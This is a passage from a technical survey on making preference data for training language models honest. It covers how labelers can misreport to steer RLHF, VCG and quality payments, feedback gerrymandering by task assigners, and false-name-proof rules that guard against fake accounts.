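$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\text{first answer's share of labels on } z - \sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta)\big)\Big] = 0.$$

This equation means that the fitted model has the same impact as answering each query by asking a randomly drawn labeler. In the example with health and travel queries, the equation's solution is 0.244. Pooled RLHF is therefore voting by issues, and is strategyproof, if labelers always pick the answer they prefer and the mix of queries is the same in use as in training. If each labeler also supplies the same share of the labels on every query, pooled RLHF is a random dictatorship.

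Lying helped in the earlier example because the developer used the scores differently. Five labelers compared answers A, B, C and D, also picking without randomness, and one of B's supporters made B win by falsely claiming to prefer C and D to A. The model always gave the highest-scoring answer, so pulling A below B was enough. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead assume that the model keeps choosing between pairs, using the fitted probabilities. The same lie then leaves B's average win rate unchanged and makes the model give C or D in place of A more often, which she doesn't want.

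The result has a third condition, which is built into the definition of welfare. RLHF with a penalty of weight β for drifting from the starting model reproduces the fitted probabilities only if β is 1 and the starting model gives both answers equally often. A smaller β moves the model towards always giving the top answer, which restores the incentive to misreport.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that RLHF is manipulable, but their proof covers a different kind of learner, one that estimates each labeler's weights and then looks for the best policy for the group. In their setting, labelers can also misreport how strongly they feel by changing how often they pick an answer, which they can't do under voting by issues.

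Wojtowicz and colleagues show that labelers can also gain from this lie under pooled RLHF. When choices are random, a labeler who picks an answer 65% of the time and rejects it 35% of the time adds only 0.3 of a vote for it. She gains by acting as though her weights were twice as large, and gains more by doubling them again. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, the fifth labeler gained 0.32 by always picking answer A. With β = 1, the same lie raises A's probability from 49% to 56% and gains her only 0.04.

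A labeler's best misreport is therefore to pick the answer they prefer every time, which is how an honest labeler behaves in the strategyproof case. If every labeler exaggerates as much as possible, pooled RLHF becomes a random dictatorship. A developer could get the same result openly by telling labelers to pick the answer they prefer, however slight the preference.

Many real labelers can't fully comply because they waver. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks an answer in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference. But they argue that the same pattern can come from having no preference or from reacting to wording and order. Whatever the cause, honest labelers who waver lose influence to those who are consistent or pretend to be.

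The condition on queries is just as strict. Suppose that training compares a detailed answer with a short one, and separately a blunt answer with a polite one, but in use the model chooses between a detailed, blunt answer and a short, polite one. One labeler likes detail by 3 and dislikes bluntness by 1, so she prefers the detailed, blunt answer by 2. Four other labelers split evenly on both training queries. If she votes honestly on both, the model gives her preferred answer 50% of the time. If she instead votes for the blunt answer on the second query, this rises to 69%.

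Good datasets may break this condition on purpose. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that language models' usual answers are too alike to show what people disagree about. When they sampled four answers normally, at least one reflected traditional values in only 15% of cases. Asking a model to write four answers representing diverse values raised this to 60%. They used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from five countries. Its comparisons reveal more about people's values because the answers differ from what a model would normally write.

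### What honest votes can cost

Counting only the direction of each preference, and not its strength, hurts people who care a lot. In the Pell Grant example, the average weight on information about the grants was 1.2, although only 20% of users wanted it. A model that always includes the information therefore scores 0.6 more than one that decides by coin toss. A random dictatorship includes it 20% of the time and scores 0.36 less than the coin toss.

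Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when queries differ in at least two directions, no random dictatorship can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible welfare, however the developer sets each person's chance of being chosen. In their construction, one person's strong preference exactly cancels everybody else's weak opposing ones. Average welfare then depends only on a tiny interest that they all share, and each person's favourite model gives that interest almost no weight. The best possible welfare is also tiny in this case, so the fraction lost is large but the amount is small. The Pell Grant example shows that the amount can also be large.

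The welfare loss is bounded if nobody can care more than anyone else. In *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026) study rules that pick one winner from a list of candidates. They require each voter's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, and likewise each candidate's features. They also require the candidates to be varied enough to reflect what each voter wants. The best possible welfare is then at most on the order of $d^3$ times what a random dictatorship achieves, where $d$ is the number of features. This guarantee is weak, because $d^3$ is 3,375 for 15 features.

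Voting on each query can even produce a model that everybody likes less than an alternative. Suppose three labelers vote on three queries, each with two possible answers. Each labeler prefers the first answer by 1 point on two queries and the second answer by 3 points on the remaining one, which is a different query for each labeler. The first answer wins every vote by two to one, but each labeler would be better off overall if the second answer had won all three, gaining 3 points on one query and losing 2 in total on the others. Benoît and Kornhauser (2009), in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*, found a similar problem in elections that fill several seats one at a time. Except under extreme conditions, such elections can produce results that all voters would want to change.

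### Losses on four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues used real preferences to estimate how much average welfare a random dictatorship would lose. They took people's choices between kidney patients, between recipients of donated food, between groups of characters in the Moral Machine's trolley problems, and between chatbot answers in Community Alignment. From Community Alignment, they used the 2,387 annotators who had given at least 20 responses. They fitted weights to each person's choices and compared an equal-chance lottery with the model that maximises average welfare.

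| Dataset | Features | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 5 | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Community Alignment | 15 | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donations | 7 | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Moral Machine | 20 | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The majority margin is the gap between the two sides' shares of the vote, so 0.60 corresponds to a split of 80% to 20%.

These losses are far from the worst case. Wojtowicz and colleagues explain that the harmful pattern, in which a few people have strong preferences and many have weak opposing ones, doesn't arise in these datasets. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agree on which features are good and disagree about how much they matter. However, the lottery loses more on the food data than on Community Alignment, where people disagree more about which features are good. The majority margin predicts the order of the losses better than this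 kind of disagreement does, though the food data come from only 19 people.

Much of the loss comes from the lottery. If labelers split 80% to 20% on every query, a randomly chosen labeler sides with the minority a fifth of the time. When the majority is right about average welfare, this loses 40% of the possible gain. The loss on Community Alignment was only 26%, which implies that people agreed more on the queries with the most at stake. A majority vote on each query is also strategyproof and would lose nothing whenever the majority is right. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't test it, so the best strategyproof rule for these datasets may lose less than the table suggests.

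The estimates also measure how strongly people feel by how consistently they choose. Somebody who cares ten times as much as others but chooses no more consistently gets weights of about the same size. The data could therefore include people who care much more than others, like the students who need Pell Grants, without the weights showing it.

Averages also hide the fact that some annotators on Community Alignment did worse under the lottery, RLHF and the model with the highest average welfare than they would have with coin tosses. At high levels of consistency, the lottery spread welfare most evenly of the three. A developer can instead set a floor below which nobody's welfare may fall, but the calculation then gives extra weight to whoever appears worst off. Protecting the worst-off person is a special case of such a floor, and Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that labelers can exploit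 a method that does this.

### Do the assumptions hold?

To test whether rewards are really weighted sums of features, Wojtowicz and colleagues added a squared term for each feature, so that its appeal could grow or fade as an answer had more of it. They compared how well the two versions predicted choices they had held back. The squared terms improved predictions for 56 of 77 people in the kidney data, where accuracy rose from 87.8% to 89.1%, but for only 3 of 19 people in the food data and 1 of 200 in the Moral Machine data. On Community Alignment, they improved accuracy but made the predicted probabilities worse. Treating preferences as linear when the squared version was true reduced welfare by at most 4%.

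This is good evidence for the kidney data, where each person made hundreds of choices. Elsewhere, the squared terms may have failed because there were too few choices per person to fit them, so their failure doesn't show that preferences are linear. On the Moral Machine data, even the linear version predicted only 60% of choices correctly, and its probabilities scored worse than a constant guess of 50%. Random errors in the fitted weights can make people look more divided than they are, so these errors may account for part of the 41.8% loss.

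The features matter more than the shape of the reward. The 15 features for Community Alignment came from a method for describing preferences in plain language, introduced in *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026). In that paper's experiments on moral dilemmas and film choices, with about 450 people each, such features improved predictions of new choices. On Community Alignment, the linear version predicted 74.5% of choices. Some of the rest is probably inconsistency, and some may reflect things people care about that the features leave out.

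If the model lacks a feature, labelers can again gain by lying. In the earlier model with one weight on detail, suppose that the other four labelers split evenly on both kinds of query. The fifth values the longer answer 5 more than the shorter one on health queries, and 1 less on travel queries. If she votes honestly, the model gives the longer answer 48% of the time on health and 46% on travel. If she votes for detail on both, these figures rise to 56% and 62%, so she gains 0.40 per health query and loses 0.16 per travel query. A lottery run separately on each query would give her no reason to lie, but the fixed model has only one weight with which to approximate it. Adding a second feature for detail on health queries would solve this problem.

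Wojtowicz and colleagues say that their guarantees are exact only if training leaves the model's internal representation unchanged and fits a linear layer on top. If training also changes the representation, the guarantees are approximate, and nobody has yet measured the size of the error.

They also concede that a developer may not know which queries a model will receive. If travel queries disappeared, the lottery would still give the longer answer 60% of the time, but the fixed model would give it only 56% of the time. In their tests, they assumed the model would receive the queries in each dataset, so the results don't show how much a mismatch would affect the model. The proof covers only the votes. A chatbot user who chooses her own prompts can vote honestly on every one and still gain influence by deciding which questions enter the training data, and how often.

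## Can payments buy honest data?

A vote on each query ignores how strongly people feel, so a majority with weak preferences can override a minority that cares a lot. With payments, the learner can count the strength of each preference and still get honest reports, as long as exaggerating costs a contributor more than she gains from it.

### Charging people for the losses they cause

A *VCG payment*, named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, is a charge equal to the loss that a contributor's report causes the others. In the earlier example with two labelers, the first labeler's lie switches the learner's choice from answer a to answer b. Answer a is worth 1/2 to each labeler, while answer b is worth 3/4 to the first and nothing to the second.

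VCG payments remove the incentive for this lie. The learner would pick a based on the second labeler's report alone. If the first labeler is honest, the learner still picks a, so she owes nothing. If she lies, the learner picks b, the second labeler loses 1/2, and the first labeler must pay 1/2. She gains only 1/4 from the switch to b, so lying leaves her 1/4 worse off.

Honest labelers sometimes have to pay too. The learner would pick b based on the first labeler's report alone. The second labeler's honest report changes the choice to a, which leaves the first labeler 1/4 worse off, so the second labeler owes 1/4. He still gains 1/4 overall, because a is worth 1/2 to him and b is worth nothing.

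In general, if the learner picks model $f$, contributor $i$ ends up with

$$v_i(f) + \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(f) \;-\; \max_g \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(g),$$

where $v_i$ is her true value for a model and $\hat v_j$ are the values that the others report. Her report can't change the last term. She therefore wants the model with the largest sum of her own true value and the others' reported values, and the learner picks exactly that model if she is honest.

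### Regression with any loss function

Dekel and colleagues use payments in regression. The learner fits the model with the smallest total error, and each contributor pays for however much her data increase everyone else's error.

Suppose the five people who want the model's number to be 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11 each lose one cent per unit of squared error. Without the person at 11, the mean would be 3.5 and the other four would have a total squared error of 5. Her honest report moves the mean to 5 and their error to 14, so she pays the difference, 9 cents. If she reports 41 to move the mean to 11, their error rises to 230 and she pays 225 cents. Lying saves her the 36 cents she would lose from her own error but adds 216 cents to her payment.

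The mean is now strategyproof, so the learner doesn't have to accept the median's larger squared error. The five people pay 12.5 cents in total. Each pays a quarter of her squared distance from the mean, so the person whose honest opinion is farthest from it pays the most. Charges shrink in larger groups. With 1,000 people at each of the five values, a person at 11 pays less than a hundredth of a cent.

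The result holds for any loss function and any class of models, including models with several coefficients fitted to many labels per person. Dekel and colleagues conjecture that, without payments, only dictatorships are strategyproof for such models. If people label only a sample of the items they care about, the guarantee is again approximate, and it takes about four times as many labels to halve the most they can gain by lying.

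Coalitions can still gain, because their members can lower each other's charges. Suppose three people prefer answer a by $1 each and two prefer b by $1 each. If everyone is honest, a wins. If one supporter of b claims to prefer it by $10, b wins by 11 to 3. Without her, a would have won by 3 to 1, so she pays $2 for a gain of $1. But if both supporters of b claim $10, b wins by 20 to 3 and would still win if either one were left out, so neither pays anything. One person with two accounts can do the same.

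### Groups that share a fine-tuned model

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a provider that fine-tunes one language model for several groups, such as the hospitals in a city. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members, and pays the provider. The provider picks the model that maximises the groups' total reward minus a penalty for differing from the starting model.

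Without payments, a group can almost always gain by lying. For example, if a group gets some value from even its least favourite answer, it can report a lower value for that answer, and the trained model will give that answer less often. Sun and colleagues prove that a version of the VCG payment makes honesty the best choice for both reports, and that honest groups never lose by taking part.

The charge has to include the drift penalty. Suppose there are two groups of one person each and two answers, A and B, which the starting model gives equally often. The first group values A at 1 and B at 0.5, and the second group has the opposite values. With honest reports and a penalty weight of 1, the model gives A half the time. If the first group reports that B is worth nothing, the model gives A 62% of the time. The first group then gains 0.061 at the second group's expense, so a charge based only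 on the second group's loss would just cancel the gain, and the first group would break even by lying. But the lie also raises the drift penalty by 0.030. If the charge includes that increase, the first group ends up 0.030 worse off than if it had reported honestly.

For common drift penalties, including the one usual in RLHF, Sun and colleagues prove that any other payment rule that makes honesty the best choice differs from theirs only by an amount that the group's own report can't change. The method tolerates some noise. If the rewards that the provider uses are within ε of the reported ones, a group with $w$ members can gain at most $2w\varepsilon$ by misreporting its reward model. The method requires the provider to maximise a sum, so it doesn't cover training that protects whoever is worst off.

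Calculating what each group owes also takes a lot of computation, because the provider has to train the model again without that group. With 20 groups, that means 21 training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can compare the final model with versions saved during training, which requires no extra runs but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Or it can stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but may leave the provider owing money to some groups.

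Experiments on Llama-2 7B tested the charge with two simulated groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humorous ones. In another, one group wanted faithful summaries and the other wanted good ones. A group that overstated its size or exaggerated its differences from the other group got a model it liked better, but the charge always outweighed the benefit. The theorem already guarantees this for a fixed set of candidate models, as used here, so the more informative finding is that such simple lies worked without the charge.

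### Auctions over generated text

In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023), Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues propose an auction in which advertisers pay to influence a text. Each advertiser submits its own language model and a bid, and the auction combines the models one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In their example, an airline and a resort in Hawaii share one advertisement.

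Under the linear rule, each model's weight is its advertiser's share of the bids. Suppose one advertiser bids $3 for the next word to be "beach", and another bids $1 for "island". The next word is then "beach" 75% of the time. The auction can do this by drawing a random threshold between 0 and 1 and using "beach" if the first advertiser's share exceeds it. If the threshold is 0.5, any bid above $1 would have been enough, so the first advertiser pays $1 for that word. As in a second-price auction, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

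Dütting and colleagues prove that such payments are possible whenever a higher bid always moves the text towards what the bidder wants. The linear rule meets this condition, but a similar rule that averages the logarithms of the probabilities doesn't. They demonstrate both rules with two advertisers on a publicly available model, and the text shifts smoothly from one advertiser to the other as the bids change.

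These payments concern the bids. Sun and colleagues point out that nothing stops an advertiser from submitting a false model. If two advertisers bid the same and their models give a word probabilities of 60% and 20%, the text uses it 40% of the time. The first advertiser can raise this to 60% by submitting a model that always uses the word, just as the person at 11 could exaggerate to move the mean. Dütting and colleagues argue that it is impractical to plan such lies word by word to improve a whole text. But an advertiser could instead train its model to mention its brand too often.

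*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias et al., 2024) uses payments to give advertisers a reason to report honestly how much each candidate answer is worth to them. The system samples candidate answers and picks one, favouring those with high reported rewards. As the number of candidates grows, the chance of each answer being picked approaches its probability under the ideal RLHF solution for the reported rewards. Because it relies on sampling, the system doesn't have to retrain a model for each set of advertisers.

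### Paying for good data

The payments above are for contributors who care what the model does. *Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence for Linear Regression* (Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, 2019) distinguishes them from contributors who need compensation for the effort of producing accurate data. This second group doesn't want to steer the model, but may send random or invented data if it pays just as much.

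Richardson and colleagues propose paying for each data point's *influence*, meaning how much it reduces the model's error on a set of test data. If the others report honestly, a contributor does best by reporting honestly too, because if she knows nothing about the truth beyond her own observation, she can't expect to improve the model by changing it. If the developer pays for each point as it arrives, the payments add up to the total reduction in error, which limits the budget however many points people send.

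Contributors earn far more for early points than for late ones. The influence of a point that arrives after $x$ others is approximately proportional to $1/(Q+x)^3$, where $Q$ is the number of random points the developer uses to start the model. With $Q = 10$, the contributor of a point that arrives after 90 others earns a thousandth of what the first contributor earned. This encourages people to contribute early, but latecomers may earn too little to justify their effort.

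Another approach compares each contributor's data with everyone else's. In *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025) pick a random data point from the other contributors and calculate what share of the others' remaining data lies at or below it. They then predict this share from the contributor's own data and penalize her by the squared error. If everyone's data come from the same source, fake data can only worsen the prediction on average, while more genuine data improves it.

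The exact version needs a prior, a probability distribution over what the data might look like. A simpler version predicts from a mixture of the contributor's data and some of the others' data. With 1,000 points in the mixture and 1,000 in the data to be predicted, a contributor can gain at most 0.0005 by lying, on a scale from 0 to 1. For text and images, the developer first converts each item into a list of numbers, then runs the comparison on each number.

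Clinton and colleagues tested the simpler version on questions about articles. When a contributor with 500 genuine questions added 500 written by a small language model, her average penalty rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011. Standard statistical tests also detected the added questions. But in a simulation with coin-toss data, each of the three standard tests they tried rewarded at least one way of adding fake tosses, while their exact method penalised all of these ways.

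Quality payments reward honesty by some amount, and a contributor who gains more than that from steering the model will still lie. If a false batch of labels costs a labeler a $50 bonus but makes the model recommend her firm's product, which is worth $500 to her, she is $450 better off. A VCG payment avoids this by charging her more the more harm she does. However, quality payments may be enough for people who care only mildly about the model, or who are too few to change it much.

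### When honest people disagree

Comparing people with their peers assumes that honest data look alike. Suppose all labelers are honest, and 80% give detailed answers a 3 while the rest give them a 9. If the developer compares each person's scores directly with everyone else's, using the squared gap described above, the average penalty is 0.03 for someone in the majority and 0.51 for someone in the minority. A labeler can reduce the penalty to zero by inventing scores that are 3 in 80% of cases and 9 in the rest. The payment then rewards labelers for predicting the group's opinions, and the developer learns nothing about each labeler's own opinions.

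Influence payments have the same problem if the test data reflect average opinion. Suppose the test value is 4 and the first four people have reported 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a mean of 3.5. If the fifth person honestly reports 11, the mean rises to 5 and the squared error on the test value rises from 0.25 to 1. Her influence is negative, so she earns nothing or owes money. She would earn the most by reporting 6, which moves the mean to exactly 4.

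Another weakness is that honesty is the best choice only if the other contributors are honest. If a group supplies a large share of the data and its members all invent it in the same way, a newcomer does best by copying them.

### Known answers and track records

Many developers check paid labelers with *golden questions*, whose answers the developers already know. This works well against carelessness. If a labeler has to get 16 of 20 two-choice questions right, someone who picks at random passes about 0.6% of the time. The check does little against steering, because a labeler who wants a more permissive model can answer every clear-cut question correctly and lie only on the contested ones, where the developer has no known answer.

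Golden questions also don't work for chatbot users, who choose their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing these users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If attentive users prefer the stronger model 70% of the time, a user who picks it 60% of the time is halfway between attentive and random. The developer then discards the votes of users who seem inattentive. In their experiments, this improved the trained models.

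The method assumes that attentive users, at least within groups of similar users, prefer the stronger model equally often. Someone who honestly likes the weaker model's style therefore looks careless. A user who votes sensibly on most topics looks attentive, even if she lies about the one topic she wants to influence.

A developer can also reward accuracy with influence instead of money. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan argue that payments to labelers involve complicated billing, so they adjust the weight of each labeler's reports. Labelers predict which answers customers will prefer. After each round, the system multiplies a labeler's weight by

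$$1 - \alpha \times (\text{her average squared error in that round}).$$

Scoring labelers by squared error rewards honest predictions. Suppose a labeler thinks there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer the first answer. If she reports 70%, her expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 100%, it is 0.30. Over $T$ rounds, the system's total error exceeds that of the best single labeler by an amount that grows only with $\sqrt{T}$, so the average gap per round shrinks to zero, which does not happen when all labelers have equal weight. Hao and Duan tested the rule on simulated labelers with randomly generated preferences.

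The proof assumes that labelers want to maximise their own weight, but their influence depends on their share of the total. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that, under rules of the same form, a forecaster can raise her expected share by misreporting. Suppose one of five forecasters thinks an event has a 50% chance and the others all say it won't happen. If it does happen, the others lose a lot of weight, so each unit of her own weight becomes a larger share of the total. She therefore gains by overstating the event's probability. With α = 0.5, reporting 60% raises her expected share from 24.19% to 24.26%.

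Forecasters gain very little by misreporting, and Freeman and colleagues remove that gain by comparing each forecaster's error with the weighted average error. Under their rule, honest reporting is the best choice for forecasters who care about their influence in the next round. On data from an online prediction contest, the rule was almost as accurate as a standard one that forecasters can manipulate.

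Neither rule stops a labeler from using her influence to steer the model. In one of Hao and Duan's simulations, with five labelers, 100 rounds and 50 prompts per round, α is about 0.12, so a labeler who lies outright on one prompt in a round loses at most 0.24% of her weight. She can build a good record on 49 prompts and use the influence it gives her to steer the model on the fiftieth. The record also measures agreement with customers, so honest labelers with unusual tastes lose influence. Customers who want to steer the model can misreport too.

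### Payments between organisations that train together

*Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) studies how to stop organisations that train a model together from leaving the work to others. A coordinator decides how much data each organisation should supply and reimburses the exact cost of supplying it. An organisation then has no reason to misdescribe its data to get a smaller share of the work. But the paper assumes that all the organisations agree on the correct labels, so none of them wants to steer the model.

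Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, do consider steering. Each participant trains its own copy of the model, sends it to its neighbours in a network, and mixes their copies into its own. A participant can steer by multiplying its *gradients*, the corrections it computes from its own data. If the five people at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11 estimate their mean this way and the person at 11 makes her gradients five times as large, the estimate moves from 5 to about 7.7.

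In their scheme, neighbours pay each other after every step. For participant $i$ with model parameters $\theta_{i,t}$ at step $t$, they calculate how abruptly its model has changed course:

$$\Delta_{i,t} = \lVert \theta_{i,t+1} - 2\theta_{i,t} + \theta_{i,t-1} \rVert^2 .$$

Of two neighbours, the one with the larger value pays the other $C_t$ times the difference. Neighbours already have each other's models, so both can check the amount. The payments always add up to zero, so nobody outside the network has to fund them.

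If everyone else is honest, a participant's total gain from manipulation stays below a fixed limit, however long training lasts. Honest participants' payments shrink to zero as training continues. In tests on handwritten characters and lines from Shakespeare, two of five participants manipulated their gradients. They gained from this when there were no payments, but honesty was their best option once $C_t$, which sets the size of the payments, was large enough.

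A stricter limit on the gain requires larger payments, which may put some organisations off joining. The scheme also doesn't stop saboteurs. Chen and Wang note that someone who only wants to disrupt training could send very small gradients and even collect money from the others.

### What the charge can't measure

All the charges for steering depend on what the model is worth to each contributor. Chen and Wang have to set $C_t$ in proportion to the most that any participant's reward can change when the model changes. If they underestimate that amount, manipulation may become profitable again.

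The same is true of the VCG charge for regression. Suppose the person at 11 loses ten cents per unit of squared error, while the learner assumes that everyone loses one cent. Her best report is about 30, which moves the mean from 5 to 8.9. She pays 115 cents instead of 9, but her loss falls from 360 cents to 46. The learner could let people report their stakes along with their labels, and VCG payments would then make both reports honest. But this only works if the learner can collect charges in proportion to the largest stakes. A company that stands to earn millions from a chatbot's recommendations might pose as an ordinary labeler, whose whole fee is smaller than the charge the company ought to pay.

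A developer who employs labelers can deduct charges from their fees, as long as each fee covers the largest possible charge. The developer can't then divide the charges equally among the labelers, because each would get back part of her own charge and lying would cost her less. Quality payments are easier to budget for. Clinton and colleagues, for example, describe a version of their scheme that stays within a fixed budget and never charges anyone.

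Chatbot users are the hardest group to charge. Dekel and colleagues doubted in 2010 that charging internet users was feasible, and few people would pay to give a thumbs-down. Paying users for good votes would avoid this problem but give people a reason to open extra accounts.

When people are charged, the outcome also depends on what they can afford. In the Pell Grant example, suppose one student values the advice on how to get a grant at $10 and four others would each pay $1 to leave it out. With VCG payments, the chatbot includes the advice and the student pays $4. If she has only $3 to spend, the chatbot leaves it out.

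## What can go wrong even when every report is honest?

Even if every report is true, someone can steer the model by changing who contributes, which questions they answer or which answers they can choose from. A strategyproof rule doesn't prevent this, because it only removes contributors' reasons to misreport.

### Choosing who judges what

Labelers rarely have time to judge every answer, so somebody has to decide who judges which. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, imagine two labelers who can each judge one chatbot answer. Alice tends to find answers about health unsafe, and Bob tends to find answers about politics unsafe. If Alice gets the politics answer and Bob gets the health answer, the dataset will probably contain no complaints. If they swap, it will probably contain two. Both labelers are honest and each answer gets one judgment either way.

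Liu and colleagues tested whether the person who hands out the tasks, whom they call the *collector*, can steer a trained model like this. Their simulated collector had people's past judgments and the content of the new items, but not anyone's judgments of those items. It predicted every person's judgment of every item and chose the assignment with the highest predicted total. It couldn't change how many items each person judged or how many people judged each item. In the safety tests, it also had to keep the demographic mix of each item's judges. The researchers used datasets in which people had already judged many of the same items, so they could look up each assigned person's real judgment. They then trained a model on those judgments and tested it on items it hadn't been trained on.

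Because workloads are fixed, the collector can't use the most obvious trick, giving more work to strict judges. A judge who is harsher than average on every topic adds the same amount to the total whichever topics the collector assigns her. The collector gains only from judges who are harsh about some topics and lenient about others.

In the tests on conversational safety, the collector tried to make the model flag more answers as unsafe. The table compares the result with the average over six assignments that ignored people's judgments.

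| Dataset | People | Judgments per person | Change in share of answers flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, first split | 104 | 3 | +63 points | 48 to 77 |
| Smaller, second split | 104 | 3 | +5 points | 0.05 to 13 |
| Larger | 144 | 3 | +9 points | 5 to 13 |
| Larger | 144 | 9 | +6 points | −3 to 14 |

The 63-point result is an outlier, and the other effects are modest. The last row is also less certain than it looks. When Liu and colleagues first compared the model in that row with only two neutral assignments, the change was −5.5 points, and nearly all of the difference came from the choice of neutral assignments. Models trained on different neutral assignments differed on 13% of the answers. An auditor who saw a six-point shift in that setting couldn't tell whether steering or chance had caused it.

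The evidence is more consistent for a dataset in which 48 people rated how hazardous video clips looked. Each person rated 18 clips, and each clip had three raters. The collector could raise the model's average rating by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale or lower it by 3.5. Raising the average increased the share of clips that the model rated as highly hazardous by 12 percentage points, and lowering it reduced that share by 9.

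To steer the model, the collector needed to know who objects to what. When Liu and colleagues kept each person's past ratings but shuffled which clips they belonged to, the gap between the model steered up and the one steered down fell from 7.0 points to about zero. With only 16 past ratings per person instead of 288, the gap was 2.3 points. A developer could therefore limit the danger by keeping individual rating histories away from whoever assigns the tasks.

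Another remedy is to set some of the assignments by a rule that doesn't depend on judgments and let the collector choose the rest. When such a rule set half of them, the gap fell from 7.0 points to 2.8 for one image model and from 9.0 to 3.5 for another. Nobody had to do more work, and the dataset was just as large. Setting every assignment by rule would leave the collector no influence, but then nobody could match tasks to people's expertise or free time. Liu and colleagues also tried making each person judge a set number of items of each type, which narrowed the gap somewhat on the videos but didn't help on the chatbot answers.

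In theory, a collector can do much more by choosing who judges which pair. Suppose 27 people each rank three answers, and majorities of 15 to 12 prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. Each person judges only one pair, so each pair gets nine judgments. Liu and colleagues prove that for some sets of rankings, the collector can decide each pair's result independently, getting either a 7 to 2 vote with the real majority or a 6 to 3 vote against it. The collector could even produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Strategyproofness doesn't prevent this, because a majority vote already gives none of the 27 people a reason to lie. However, the proof uses a specially constructed population, and the collector has to know everybody's ranking.

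### One person with many accounts

In the earlier example with five people at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11, the median was 4. Suppose the person at 11 opens four more accounts and reports 11 from each. The median of the nine reports is now 11, even though every report is honest. Under a random dictatorship, the same accounts raise her chance of being drawn from 20% to 56%. The median is group strategyproof, but that guarantee covers only coalitions that change their reports, not people who add new ones.

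Sending extra data from one account can have the same effect. Project-and-fit replaces each person's labels with the predictions of her own best model. It returned 10 when Anna's labels were 10, 10 and 0 and Ben's were 0 and 0, because Anna's labels were replaced with three tens. If Ben sends his two labels twice, the learner takes the median of three tens and four zeros, which is 0.

Yan and Chen (2020), in *Strategyproof Facility Location Mechanisms with Richer Action Spaces*, show how to prevent this when the model is a single number. The learner still uses each person's own best number, but counts it only once, however many labels that person sends. Ben then gains nothing by copying or hiding labels. But the method requires a record of which labels come from the same person. Yan and Chen prove that without one, when a person may hold several labels, the only strategyproof rules ignore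 the data and always return the same number.

A rule is *false-name-proof* if nobody can gain by using several accounts, even when the learner can't detect them. In *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money*, Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo (2011) found all such rules for choosing a single number that treat all accounts alike and never pick an outcome when everybody would prefer another. Under each of these rules, the developer chooses a default in advance. The model keeps the default if there are reports on both sides of it, and otherwise takes the report closest to it.

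With a default of 6, our five people get 6. The person at 11 can't change this however many accounts she creates, because she can't remove the reports below 6. But one honest person can also block everybody else. Suppose the default is 0, 999 people want 10, and one wants 0. The model stays at 0, and the total distance from what people want is 999 times the smallest possible total.

Having only two options doesn't help if accounts are free. According to *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008), the best false-name-proof rule that treats both options alike picks an option only if the vote is unanimous. Otherwise it tosses a coin, even if the vote is 100 to 1.

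A small cost per extra account changes this. Suppose each one costs a share $c$ of what winning is worth to a voter. If both options have votes, the best rule picks the leading option with probability

$$\min\{1,\ \tfrac12 + c \times \text{lead}\}.$$

If $c$ is 0.15, a lead of two votes gives an 80% chance of winning. An extra vote raises the chance of winning by at most 15 percentage points, so it is worth no more than it costs. Close results are rare in large groups, so the rule almost always picks the option that most people want.

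However, supporters can share the cost of an account. If two people split the price of one account, each pays 7.5% of what winning is worth to them and gains 15%. Wagman and Conitzer also derive the best rule that withstands this cost sharing. If $c$ is 0.1 and each option has between a third and two thirds of the support, this rule goes against the majority at least 40% of the time when there are very many voters. Like the charges for steering, the cost per account has to grow with what a voter stands to gain.

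### What it takes to keep fake accounts out

Most platforms therefore try to keep fake accounts out, or give them little weight. Tournesol, a website where people compare YouTube videos to decide which ones to recommend more widely, does both. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022) explain in *Solidago* that a user gets full trust by confirming an email address from an organisation that doesn't hand out addresses freely. An address at the World Health Organization qualifies, but one from Proton Mail doesn't, because anybody can open several.

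Hoang and colleagues call relying on such users alone "very exclusive", so Tournesol also lets users vouch for each other. A fully trusted user who vouches for one person gives them about 0.13 units of trust. Her vouches can add at most four units in total, no matter how many accounts she vouches for or how much those accounts vouch for one another. This limits the damage from one corrupt user, but someone without the right employer or a trusted user to vouch for them still starts with no trust.

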